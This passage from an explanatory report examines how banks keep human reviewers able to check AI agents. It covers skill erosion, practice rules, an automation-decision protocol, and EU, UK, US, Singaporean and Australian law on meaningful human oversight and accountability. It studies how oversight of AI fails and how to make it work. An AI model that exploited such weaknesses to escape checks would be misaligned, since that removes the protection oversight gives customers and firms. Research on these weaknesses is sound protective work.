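| Most informative | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These are simulation results, not measurements, but the formula shows why the organisation makes this choice. If the organisation with the best checker raised its own skill from 0.48 to 2.46, its catch rate would rise only from 99.3% to 99.6% while the checker worked, but from 21.5% to 50% when the checker failed. Since the checker usually works, the organisation decides that the extra practice isn't worthwhile.

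The result depends on people and the checker supplying the same kind of evidence. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, for example by finding odd patterns that only an expert can interpret. A firm with such a tool would have more reason to keep its experts.

The differences between the organisations shrink as an outage goes on, because all of them start rebuilding skill at once. Most of the harm comes early, before new training takes effect. Gan and Gan therefore argue that a promise to retrain does not count as a reserve. Suppose a bank needs the equivalent of five skilled people throughout an outage, loses 10% of its capacity each month, and gets no benefit from new training until four months after the outage begins. By the last month before the training takes effect, its capacity will have shrunk to 0.9³, or 72.9%, of its starting level. It must therefore start with 5 ÷ 0.729,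 or about 6.9 people. Processing payments by hand during the outage would probably keep everyone in practice, though, in which case the bank could start with fewer.

### Practice, training and staffing

Aviation has dealt with this problem for longer than finance. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand during ordinary flights as well as in training, citing an increase in manual handling errors. US rules also require an airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

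Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. In other research, pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to control the aircraft better than the thinking skills needed to fly manually. A payments clerk may similarly remember how to enter a payment long after she has become worse at recognizing suspicious account changes.

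In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the aviation regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Similarly, a bank that encourages staff to practise their skills won't know whether they do so unless it records the practice.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. A strict version might resemble the rules for US nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. If each of the bank's five staff spent seven days a quarter processing payments by hand, together they would handle 1,400 payments, or about 2% of the quarter's total, and spend about a tenth of their working time doing so. Supplier payments are less dangerous than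 reactors, so staff may need less practice, but firms would have to test how much less.

The practice also has to include difficult payments. If the bank saves time by giving staff only simple invoices, they will maintain their skills only on the work they are least likely to get wrong. Staff can train on difficult past cases with known answers without delaying anyone's payment. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training.

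Rotating staff can keep them in practice and spread knowledge among them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between versions of a task with and without AI. This would have helped AccComp, which relied on one employee to keep the others informed. But if a bank rotates people through too many jobs, it may end up with nobody who has processed enough payments to handle a disputed one.

A bank can test its whole fallback arrangement with a timed exercise. Staff process a day's payments, some with seeded errors, without the agent, and the bank records how many they finish and how many errors they catch. The exercise should use copies of past payments, because five people working on a real day's payments would leave 800 undone. It can also uncover problems unrelated to skill, such as a confusing manual screen or staff who lost access to the payment system when the bank removed unused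 permissions. Citigroup's $81 trillion credit started on a back-up screen that staff rarely used, and a rehearsal might have revealed the screen's 15 prefilled zeros.

Gan and Gan warn against drawing conclusions from an impressive demonstration run with every resource available. A bank whose plan covers three days should test all three, with the usual number of staff away. In their model, a single exercise with 100 wrong cases and 100 correct ones can distinguish a team that catches half of errors from one that catches 90%, but it can't reliably detect the small decline in skill over one period.

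Juniors need time to learn before they depend on the agent. If a new clerk needs to process 500 payments by hand to learn the job and manages 20 a day, she will spend 25 working days on work the agent could have done almost immediately. Her manager sees the delay now, while the benefit may come years later in another department. The bank should therefore pay for the training from a budget the manager can't cut, and test at the end whether the clerk can process payments alone, because AccComp's sessions show that attendance proves little.

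A minimum staffing rule should count only people who have recently passed such a test, not everyone with a payments job title. If the bank needs five at work and a fifth of its staff are usually away, it has to employ seven. Between outages, they can review the agent's work or handle disputes with suppliers. Before cutting jobs that an agent has made unnecessary, the bank should run the fallback exercise with only the people it plans to keep.

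### A protocol for deciding what to automate

These remedies all assume that the agent has already taken over the work. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose assessing the loss of human ability before a firm decides to automate. Their protocol comes from Santander's AI lab but isn't official bank policy. It puts a role through five tests, or "gates", and stops at the first one the role fails:

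| Gate | The role fails if | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation's net benefit is below 15% | Keeps the human role |
| Know-how that is hard to write down | Risk score is 0.70 or more | Keeps the human role |
| Ability to recover from failures | Risk score is 0.70 or more | Keeps the human role |
| Regulation | Risk score is 0.70 or more | Lets AI act under human supervision |
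| Trust and staff relations | Risk score is 0.70 or more | Lets AI assist while a person decides |

A role that passes all five still gets human supervision if the weighted average of its four risk scores is 0.60 or more. This catches roles with several moderate risks.

The risk score for know-how is 0.4(1 − κ) + 0.3*I* + 0.3*C*, where κ is how fully someone can write the work down, *I* is how hard the knowledge would be to rebuild, and *C* is how critical the role is. Each variable ranges from 0 to 1. In the examples, senior reviews of system design score 0.80 and stay with people, while invoice entry scores 0.00 and is automated under the protocol.

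Typing in invoices probably deserves that score, but paying suppliers also involves judging whether a changed account number is genuine. If the bank scores the whole job as "invoice entry", it may automate the judgement along with the typing. The protocol does include useful questions, including how long training takes, whether a manual backup exists, and whether only a few people have the knowledge. AccComp's managers would have benefited from answering the last two before they withdrew the software.

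Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also recognise that several sensible decisions can add up to too much automation. They calculate the share of a process's working time that the firm has automated and give a warning when it reaches 80%, for example when an agent does 8 of the 10 minutes of work on a payment. But they drop the warning if regulation requires human involvement in one of the remaining steps. This exception is a mistake, because a legal requirement for a reviewer doesn't keep the reviewer skilled. The bank could meet the requirement with someone who has never prepared a payment and has 28.8 seconds to review each one.

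The protocol also assumes that the risk to a firm's ability to recover falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable, so a role that scores 0.75 today would drop to 0.69 in three years and pass that gate. But in Gan and Gan's model, better automation can leave an organisation less able to cope when the automation fails. The protocol partly allows for this by raising the know-how score by 0.03 a year, but a role that starts well below 0.70 on know-how could still pass both gates.

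The lab's staff chose the protocol's weights and thresholds by consensus, and the examples are simplified. A study comparing the protocol with past decisions has no results yet, and two analysts could score the same role differently. For now, the protocol's questions are more useful to a bank than its scores.

### Which skills can a firm afford to lose?

Keeping every skill that an agent replaces would waste much of the money it saves. Penttinen, in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, accepts that firms have to let obsolete skills go to benefit from automation. The trouble starts when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand. A bank can therefore ask of each skill whether anyone needs it to check the agent or to take over from it:

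| Skill | Needed for checking? | Needed for fallback? |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a change of account is genuine | Yes | Yes |
| Matching an invoice to its order | Yes | Yes |
| Entering a payment on the manual screen | No | Yes |
| Typing invoices quickly | No | Only if no simpler software can read them |
| Formatting a report that the bank no longer uses | No | No |

The answers in the fallback column can depend on the bank's other options. Gan and Gan note that the human reserve can be small, or even zero, if a firm can safely delay the work, use a second system or get outside help in time. A bank that can pay all its suppliers three days late doesn't need 25 people who can process payments by hand, but it still needs someone who can recognise a wrong payment while the agent is running.

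A good enough checker can more than make up for the errors that a firm misses because its staff have lost skill. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3% of errors during outages, compared with 23.0% for the organisation with the worst. But outages are uncommon, and the best checker catches so many errors the rest of the time that its organisation misses only 8.8% of all errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% for the other. Requiring the organisation with the best checker to keep enough skill to catch at least half of errors during any outage would raise its costs by about 15%.

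That could be worth the money if errors are more common or more expensive during an outage. A fraudster who learns that a bank's agent is down may send his invoices that day. The bank can also decide in advance to hold more payments whenever the agent is off, which is a cheaper defence. In the simulation, letting staff wrongly flag 20% of correct cases instead of 5% raises the catch rate of the least skilled organisation from 21.5% to 50.6%. If the bank's five staff process 198 correct payments a day during an outage, they would wrongly hold about 40 of them instead of 10, delaying payment to about 30 more suppliers.

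## When does a human check count in law, and who answers if it fails?

A bank may employ a reviewer because a law requires one, whether or not she catches errors. Under data protection law, it matters whether a person really took part in a decision about an individual. Financial regulators care more about whether the firm controlled its business properly and which manager was in charge. Several of the best-known rules do not cover the supplier-payments reviewer, who has 28.8 seconds per payment.

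### Token involvement under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

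Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a bank can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. For the check to count, the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the system's output without influencing the result doesn't count as a human check.

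The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

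The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the lender's final step had counted as the decision, the woman would have had little protection, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it and the lender couldn't have explained how the score was calculated.

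So a firm can't rely on an employee's signature on the refusal letter. Suppose an agent recommends refusing 200 loan applications and a loan officer refuses 198 of them. After SCHUFA, a court might well treat the agent's recommendations as the decisions. But the officer may have checked carefully and agreed so often because the agent was right. The Court of Justice didn't say how strongly a decision must draw on a recommendation for the ruling to apply, and its case involved two separate companies, not a bank reviewing its own agent's work. The bank's best defence would be evidence of how the officer reviews applications, such as which documents she opens and how many deliberately planted errors she catches.

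### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 from February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes credit scoring. The Act sets no minimum review time or override rate, but it lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

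Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. A UK bank can let a machine make most significant decisions alone, though the limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The bank must tell people about these decisions and let them put their case, have a person intervene and contest the outcome.

UK banks therefore have less reason to pay someone just to click "approve". A bank could let its agent refuse loans and assign its reviewers to the appeals. A reviewer handling an appeal has information the agent didn't have, such as the applicant's explanation that a debt on her record belongs to someone else. But many people who are wrongly refused will never appeal.

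### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates the design of the system as well as the person's role. Under Article 14, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
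- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the firm using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This resembles the Financial Stability Board's test of ability, authority and incentive, but omits incentive. A bank could train its reviewer and let her stop any decision, but still judge her by how fast she clears cases.

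In finance, the Act's list of high-risk uses covers systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or give them credit scores, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The credit category expressly excludes fraud detection, and the list doesn't include car insurance, lending to companies or supplier payments. A system that only does preparatory work for a listed use can also be exempt from the high-risk rules, unless it profiles people.

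These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. Until then, lenders don't have to comply with Article 14, and courts will have few chances to say what effective oversight means.

### The UK Senior Managers Regime

At UK financial firms, the Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for particular areas of the business. The regulator can take action against a senior manager if the firm broke a rule in her area and she failed to take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulator has to prove this, so a bad payment doesn't automatically make her liable.

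The UK has no separate senior-manager role for AI, and FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* describes this as the regulator's settled position. At the bank in the payments example, the person responsible would probably be the head of operations, who usually answers for a bank's internal technology. She doesn't have to examine payments herself, but she may have to show why she believed the agent and its reviewer were working properly.

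HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports complaints that it is unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand. The FCA considers this accountability reasonable.

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change retail finance. His review, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), came out on 6 July. Mills concluded that the overall regulatory framework "remains sound", as quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026). Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that none of the review's respondents wanted to change the regime's accountability model.

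But Skadden also reports that Mills found the regime works well for AI in "Operator, Collaborator and Consultant modes". Feng, McDonald and Zhang use these names in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) for the first three of five roles a person can have when working with an agent. The last two are approver and observer. If Mills uses the names in the same way, his finding does not cover the payments reviewer, who has the fourth role because they approve what the agent has prepared.

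A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says firms will have to decide whether a person approves actions beforehand, supervises the work as it happens or reviews only the exceptions. The further a firm moves from prior approval, the less clear it is what a senior manager must do. CMS's *The Mills Review* identifies the "reasonable steps" duty as an open question, because a manager may answer for an AI system's decisions without having meaningful control over them. According to CMS, the review doesn't resolve this, and planned reforms to the senior managers regime aren't expected to either. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how the regime applies when decisions are spread across several systems, and that firms show results through continuous monitoring instead of one-off validation.

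### The FCA's guide to good and poor practice

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on accountability and the level of assurance expected from senior managers when AI causes harm.

The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), its guide to good practice and areas for improvement, on 19 October. The guide contains 20 short case studies but creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each AI model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it.

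Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that human review doesn't automatically reduce risk and can create false comfort while problems with the model or its governance remain. The FCA doesn't expect senior managers to become technical specialists, but they must understand the risks well enough to oversee them. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA also found some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions.

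BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that the guide sheds little light on what the regulator expects. He has a point, since a head of operations still can't tell from "meaningful" oversight or "reasonable steps" how much checking is enough. The FCA could describe the evidence it would accept, such as how well a reviewer catches deliberately planted errors, instead of setting a minimum review time, which reviewers could wait out.

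The FCA plans to work with industry and AI companies on a framework for agents covering identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). It also says firms' incident reporting must include significant AI failures and near misses.

### Rules in the United States

FINRA Rule 3110 requires each US broker-dealer to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to make its staff comply with securities laws and FINRA's rules, and it gives the firm final responsibility for proper supervision. The firm must have procedures for a registered principal (a licensed supervisor) to review its securities transactions, and must keep written evidence of those reviews. FINRA lets firms concentrate detailed review on the riskiest transactions, much as the bank in the payments example could send its reviewer only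 the riskiest 100. But a principal who approves a transaction without checking it leaves the same signature as one who reviews it carefully, so the written record alone can't show whether the supervision was any good.

Banks have less guidance. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* expressly excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to use their general risk management to decide how to control these systems. Even for the models it covers, the guidance isn't enforceable. Examiners won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

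The guidance therefore covers a conventional model that scores a borrower, but not an agent that reads the score and raises the borrower's credit limit, although the agent can do more damage. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that bankers have to work out for themselves how to handle agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported that the agencies still planned to request information on generative and agentic AI. Such a request only gathers comments, so any guidance on agents would come later.

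The US guidance does contain a useful standard for the people who test models, whose work it calls "effective challenge". They should have the right expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. A bank could apply the same standard to whoever evaluates its payments agent. The payments reviewer probably lacks that standing, since she can hold a payment but can't make anyone fix the agent.

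### Singapore and Australia

MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. The guidelines set out what MAS expects as a supervisor, unlike the SAFR framework, which is for runtime checks. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Firms remain accountable for AI that other companies build or run for them. If they can't reduce its risks to an acceptable level, they should consider limiting, suspending or replacing it.

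The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that firms must list their uses of AI and the people accountable for them. Uses that heavily affect customers, such as credit decisions and insurance underwriting, need stronger controls, while a basic policy is enough for proofreading emails. Firms have until October 2027 to set up their governance, inventories and risk assessments, and until October 2028 to meet the expectations on testing, monitoring and human control. MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need more guidance.

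In Australia, APRA expects boards to understand AI well enough to set strategy and challenge management, but in late 2025 it found that many were still developing the technical literacy this requires. Boards must also oversee an AI strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite and includes clear triggers for acting when a system goes wrong. APRA expects human involvement in high-risk decisions, but its letter doesn't define which decisions are high-risk. APRA says it will take stronger supervisory action against firms that fail to control AI risks adequately and will pursue enforcement where appropriate.

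### What the rules mean for 28.8 seconds per payment

The table applies these rules to the bank that pays 1,000 suppliers' invoices a day.

| Rule | Does it cover these payments? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the UK equivalent | Not if the supplier is a company; possibly if it is one self-employed person | Whether withholding a payment affects that person significantly enough |
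| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | How courts will interpret effective oversight for the uses it does cover |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Yes, at a UK bank | What evidence would prove that a manager took reasonable steps |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Generally no, because these aren't securities transactions | How much of a principal's review an agent may do |
| US model-risk guidance | No, it excludes agents | Whether the agencies will write guidance for agents |
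| MAS guidelines | Yes, at a Singapore bank, with human control expected from October 2028 | What MAS will add for agents |
| APRA's expectations | Yes, at an Australian bank | Whether supplier payments are high-risk decisions |

None of these rules sets a minimum review time, so giving the reviewer 28.8 seconds isn't unlawful in itself. But if a large fraud got through, the UK head of operations would be in a weak position, because she could easily have worked out that the reviewer couldn't open the order and ring the supplier in that time. If she had also never measured how many errors the reviewer caught, she would struggle to explain why she thought the check worked.

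Her position would be much stronger if the bank had sent the reviewer only the 100 riskiest payments, tested the reviewer with planted errors, and set a hard limit on the total the agent could pay any one account. She might then count as having taken reasonable steps even though a forged invoice got through. This is an interpretation of the general standard, which no published decision seems to have applied to an AI agent.

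The legal position changes if the same reviewer spends 28.8 seconds on each personal loan application at an EU bank. She can hardly consider all the relevant data in that time, so a regulator would probably treat the decisions as solely automated. The bank would then have to rely on an exception in Article 22 and provide the safeguards that go with it. From December 2027 it would also have to meet the AI Act's requirements. The law would therefore protect someone applying for a €500 loan from a hurried review far more directly than it would a company waiting for a €500,000 payment.

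### The moral crumple zone

When a reviewer approves a bad payment, the log records her name but not who decided to give her 1,000 payments a day. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, despite having had little control over what went wrong. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

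Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' mistakes, although confusing displays and automation had helped cause those mistakes.

A later criminal case fits her argument well. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's weak supervision of its drivers and its failure to address their complacency about the automation. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had clearly neglected her job, but the job was to watch for rare failures, which people are known to do badly.

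Financial regulators would reply that their rules put responsibility higher up. The FCA, FINRA and MAS all hold the firm accountable, and the UK regime also holds a named senior manager accountable. The cases described earlier mostly support this view. Regulators fined Citigroup for the London basket trade and Knight Capital for its malfunctioning order router.

The closest test of a senior manager's duty involves an ordinary computer system. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the system's supplier properly. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without challenging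 them enough. A manager who accepts an AI vendor's assurances as readily could face a similar finding.

These penalties don't disprove Elish's argument, because a bank that is fined can still quietly dismiss the reviewer. UK conduct rules apply to most bank staff, not only senior managers, and require them to act with "due skill, care and diligence". A bank could discipline the payments reviewer under that rule for missing an error she had no time to find, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

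A senior manager can also be blamed for something she barely controlled, a complaint that HCR Law reports. But the head of operations, unlike the reviewer, can lower the agent's payment limit, hire more reviewers, or refuse to launch the agent until someone has tested it. That is a good reason to hold her responsible for the arrangement and the reviewer only for what the reviewer could reasonably have caught within it.

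### Does accountability make people check better?

There is some evidence that people oversee automated systems better when they have to answer for the results. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had volunteers do simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Volunteers told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias.

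*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), an earlier simulator study with professional pilots, however, found that accountability imposed from outside made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Perhaps professionals already expect to answer for their work, so an extra reminder adds little. If so, threatening the payments reviewer with discipline may not help, especially since it wouldn't give her any more time.

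The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias has weaker support. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's lending experiment followed the biased model as readily as the fair one despite a warning. This suggests that a warning alone is a poor safeguard, though the experiment did not test Article 14.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people usually can't perform the oversight these policies require. He also argued that requiring a human check can make a flawed system seem legitimate and let its designers avoid responsibility. He proposed requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. His subject was government, but a bank could also test its reviewer before giving an AI agent access to the payment system.

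Evidence on the Senior Managers Regime comes largely from the people it governs. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of firms surveyed said the regime was improving individuals' behaviour. Firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator this, and the evaluation didn't measure whether anyone had become better at catching errors. Still, a manager who could be fined will plausibly ask harder questions before launching an agent. A regulator could test whether accountability improves oversight by comparing the share of errors reviewers catch before and after a named manager becomes responsible for them.
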